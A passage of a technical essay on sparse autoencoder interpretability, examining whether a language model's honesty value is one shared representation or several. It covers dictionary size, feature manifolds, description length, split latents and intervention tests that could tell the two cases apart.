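If the code is purely compositional, the result is zero for every token. In the example with 7, it is 2.

The argument from sharper predictions is weaker for larger models. Their later layers can combine "the" with "physics", so a middle layer doesn't need a direction for the combination. A specific direction could also add to the general ones instead of replacing them. For example, a model might represent honesty, medicine and a small correction for honest medical answers, such as a tendency to recommend seeing a doctor. Honesty in general and honest medical advice would then both be real features.

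### No canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). Their stitching and meta-SAE experiments suggest that no single dictionary size yields such a set. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task.

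This works well when the task has its own measure of success. Someone building a monitor can choose the dictionary whose latents best detect dishonesty in held-out contexts, without knowing how many honesty features the model has.

The advice is less helpful for deciding whether the chatbot has one value or three, because anyone who wants to find one latent can choose the small dictionary. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for matching a dictionary's size to a task. The failure of SAEs to find canonical units also doesn't show that a model has none. In the invented grid of three values and ten contexts, the model has thirteen directions by construction, but a wide SAE learns thirty latents.

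A defender of the pragmatic view can accept all this and conclude that nobody should state the unification claim in terms of latents. In their geometric account of concepts, Zhang and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about calling units "atomic". The set of inputs that activate a latent is itself a concept, which may have no name in any human language, so a latent that looks like a mixture to us may be simple for the model.

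They also prove that more latents can't always separate a concept from everything else. Suppose some dishonest answers lie directly between two groups of honest ones in activation space. A group of latents that must all fire together can't cover both honest groups without also covering the dishonest answers between them, however many latents it contains. (This holds for SAEs with ordinary ReLU encoders, in which each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary.)

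### Features that no finite count describes

The views so far assume that features are separate items. A model might instead represent something continuous, such as the time of day, along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. Bricken and colleagues suggested that manifolds might explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

The simplest example is a circle of radius 1. Suppose an SAE has $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions and only the closest one fires. The average squared error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero, so adding latents always helps somewhat, even though the circle isn't made up of 4, 8 or 16 parts.

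Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The loss fell gradually as more latents divided the circle into smaller arcs, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. They then asked how this would affect a large dictionary, which must divide its latents among many features.

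In this model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, new latents are increasingly best used to divide the common manifolds more finely instead of covering rare features. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common feature was a manifold. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to that one manifold.

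A circle would not cause this, because its error in the calculation above falls roughly as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is 2. For a manifold with $d$ dimensions, the same reasoning gives $\beta = 2/d$, which is below 0.5 only if $d$ is greater than 4. A value might have that many dimensions if it varies continuously with many things, such as the subject, the stakes and the listener's expertise.

Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, the SAEs did not keep dividing the manifold and the loss levelled off early, which counts against the worry. Honest advice could well vary in strength like this. We don't know whether SAEs trained on real models waste latents on manifolds, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. Many latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity close to 1 would be one sign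 that they do.

If a value does lie on a manifold, the number of latents that represent it depends mainly on the SAE. The unification claim could still be true if the shared representation is one connected surface in one subspace.

### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule for choosing a size. They imagine sending a model's activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent, the sender must say which of the $D$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and how strongly it fires, which takes $B$ bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

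$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. The best size gives the shortest total description.

For GPT-2, a dictionary of 25,000 latents with 65 active per token and $B = 7$ needs about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, though this loses less information. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one would ever be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by $B$ where the formula adds it.)

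A researcher applies the rule by setting a limit on reconstruction error, training SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it, and comparing their description lengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments, and very wide, sparse ones learned something close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

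We can also use the rule to decide whether to split latents. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and we record only whether each latent fires. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B needs 0.94 bits per input. A dictionary with separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" always has a lower L0, but it needs slightly more bits, 0.95, when A and B are independent. When they occur together on 8% of inputs, it needs 0.69 bits, so splitting is better.

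This looks promising for values, but the result depends on how the sender encodes the latents. In the grid, describing each latent separately takes 7.4 bits for the thirteen general latents and only 6.3 for the thirty combinations. The rule would therefore split honesty into ten latents, although the model represents it once. Describing latents separately wastes bits on specifying which values and contexts are absent. A better code would name one value and one context, or one of the thirty combinations. Either takes $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. The rule would then select the thirteen general latents, because the decoder takes less space to send with thirteen directions than with thirty.

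Ayonrinde and colleagues favour such codes for hierarchies. If the sender first reports whether a general feature is present, and mentions the specific one only when the general one is, the description is always shorter than with two latents that never fire together. The difference can be small: if 20% of inputs contain honest advice and a quarter of that advice is medical, the first description takes 0.884 bits and the second takes 0.896.

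So under the rule, a researcher chooses a code and an error limit instead of a dictionary size. This is still an improvement, because the researcher can fix both before seeing how many honesty latents result. But the shortest description of a model's activations may not match how later layers use them.

### Four children with a shared direction

None of these positions settles what follows when one latent becomes several. Suppose a small dictionary has one honesty latent with the direction $\mathbf{g}$, and a larger one has four, for medicine, law, money and personal life. Each of the four has the direction

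$$\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{g} + 0.5\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ and the four vectors $\mathbf{r}_i$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two of the children then have a cosine similarity of $1/1.25 = 0.80$. Each child has a similarity of 0.89 with $\mathbf{g}$, and the average of all four has a similarity of 0.97 with it. The number of latents has gone from one to four, but anyone who averages their directions recovers almost exactly the original direction. The increase in the count is therefore no evidence against a shared representation.

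The shared direction doesn't prove that there is one value, either. It might represent the tone of careful advice, or the fact that someone asked for advice. Later layers might read honesty only from $\mathbf{r}_{\text{med}}$ in medical answers and only from $\mathbf{r}_{\text{law}}$ in legal ones.

The shared part accounts for 80% of each child's squared length, but that doesn't settle the question, because a large part of a vector can have little effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that divided the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, chosen for its likely influence on the model's later words, held 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. In another case Shi and colleagues cite,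 one dictionary used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the model's output after the first token of a text, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, put the distinction into a formula. They compare two latents by their decoder directions, by the inputs on which they fire, and by their effects on the output. If the rest of the model acts like a fixed matrix $\mathbf{J}$, the similarity of their effects is

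$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j,\ \mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_k)$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ measures how much the two latents fire together. Perpendicular directions can have identical effects, because $\mathbf{J}$ may send both to the same place. The reverse is possible too. If $\mathbf{J}$ sends $\mathbf{g}$ to zero, two children with a similarity of 0.80 can have entirely unrelated effects.

The formula can mislead when applied to split latents. If the medical and legal children never fire on the same token, $\rho_{jk}$ is zero, so the product is zero even if both make answers honest in exactly the same way. Only the second factor matters for the unification claim.

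### Interventions that separate the cases

One test is to steer legal answers with the medical child. The child contains both $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{med}}$, so either could cause a positive result. If $\mathbf{g}$ represents a careful tone, a grader might score the answers as more honest even if they are not.

A researcher can do better by intervening on the two parts separately. The table gives the predictions for medical answers under three simple hypotheses. If the value is unified, later layers read honesty from $\mathbf{g}$ in every context. If the values are separate, later layers read it only from the part specific to the current context. If the values merge later, any of the specific parts makes an answer more honest in any context.

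| Intervention on medical answers | Unified value | Separate values | Values that merge later |
|---|---|---|---|
| add the legal child | more honest | no change | more honest |
| remove $\mathbf{g}$ | less honest | no change | no change |
| remove $\mathbf{r}_{\text{med}}$ | no change | less honest | less honest |
| replace the medical child with the legal one | no change | less honest | no change |

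If adding the legal child works, it rules out fully separate values. It can't distinguish a unified value from values that merge later, but removing $\mathbf{g}$ can. Replacing one child with another keeps $\mathbf{g}$ and changes only the specific part, so it tests whether medical answers depend on the medical version.

The average of all four children contains a little of $\mathbf{r}_{\text{med}}$, so it is safer to estimate the shared direction from the other three. That estimate still has a similarity of 0.96 with $\mathbf{g}$. Removing $\mathbf{g}$ moves an activation twice as far as removing the specific part, so each removal should be compared with moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. A choice between an honest and a dishonest medical answer in the same tone would help separate honesty from medical content and tone.

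Real results may fall between the columns. If removing $\mathbf{g}$ lowered honesty by 30 percentage points in every context, and removing the specific part lowered it by 10, most but not all of the effect would be shared. Nobody seems to have run such tests on split latents, so we don't know which pattern is common.

### When a latent's label does not describe its effect

Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label based on the texts that activate a latent describes what its encoder reads, not what its decoder writes. They compared both with the model's vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers recognised particular input words but promoted no coherent set of output words. By the final layer, more than half of latents promoted such a set. If honesty splits by subject in an early layer, the resulting latents may differ mainly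 in which words they recognise.

Even a direction that affects the answers may not have the effect its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Gemma-2-2B with a latent they had labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI. They asked the model questions such as what fascinated it. Without steering, 97% of its answers contained a disclaimer and 6% were written mainly as "we". When they subtracted the latent's direction at a moderate strength, disclaimers fell to 61%, but every answer was written as "we". The text was otherwise as fluent and varied as before.

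The label predicts fewer disclaimers, but not a change of pronoun. The direction may have more to do with how the speaker refers to itself. Subtracting it may also have pushed the model into a state the latent never produces, since a latent's activation can't be negative. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a similar latent replaced many disclaimers with a contemplative voice, though most of those answers became repetitive. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other clear case, so it is unknown how often this happens.

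Another experiment shows that removing latents one at a time can miss the effect of removing them together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three latents in Qwen with nearly perpendicular directions, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they subtracted any one of the three. Subtracting all three at the same strength sometimes left only the outline of a recipe, filled with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". Codes like these appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Five other sets of three latents, matched for strength, produced none in 360 answers.

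Part of the difference between removing one latent and removing three comes from the size of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a single latent strongly enough to match the joint change did similar damage. In Qwen, a single latent at matched strength produced the codes in only 1 of 90 answers, but the numbers are too small to confirm a difference.

A researcher who removes only the medical latent of the four honesty latents and sees no change can't conclude that it does nothing, because other latents may make up for it. It would be better to also remove all four together, at a matched strength. Labels can mislead too. A latent labelled "honest medical advice" might turn out to control hedging in every subject, and the label would then suggest a split in values that doesn't exist.

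### Which readings depend on the dictionary

If "one representation" means one latent, the unification claim is relative to dictionary size, sparsity setting, random seed and training text. Two dictionaries can also share a latent only partly. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size on a small model of children's stories. They measured how much of each latent's activity they could assign to a counterpart in the other SAE. For two latents that fired on words such as "mom" and "dad", 99% of the activity of one went to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's activity. The comparison also depended on the text, with the SAEs differing about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals.

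If "one shared representation" means one direction or subspace, the claim is about the model's activations, which don't change when someone trains another SAE. An estimate made from decoder directions can still depend on the dictionary. In the example with four children, averaging only two of them would give a similarity of 0.94 with $\mathbf{g}$, and averaging ten such children would give 0.99. A supervised direction avoids this but depends on the labelled examples. Either way, the researcher has to say which layer and similarity measure they used, and how much similarity is enough.

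If "one shared representation" means one causal role, the answer doesn't depend on dictionary size as long as the intervention acts on a specified direction. It does depend on which behaviour the researcher measures and in which contexts. Switching off "the honesty latent" can have different effects in different dictionaries, because the latent may carry all of the shared direction in one and only part of it in another.

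A testable claim therefore has to name the model, the layer, the contexts, the direction and how the researcher found it, the intervention, and the size of effect that would count. For example, someone who believes the chatbot has one value could predict that removing the direction shared by honest medical and personal advice will make its legal answers less honest. They could require the drop in honesty to be at least half the drop from removing the whole honesty direction found in legal answers, and much larger than the drop from removing a random direction of the same length. Someone who believes in separate values would predict little change from removing the shared direction and a large drop from removing the part specific to law. The one-half threshold is a choice, but both sides can agree on it before the experiment, and neither has to choose a dictionary size.
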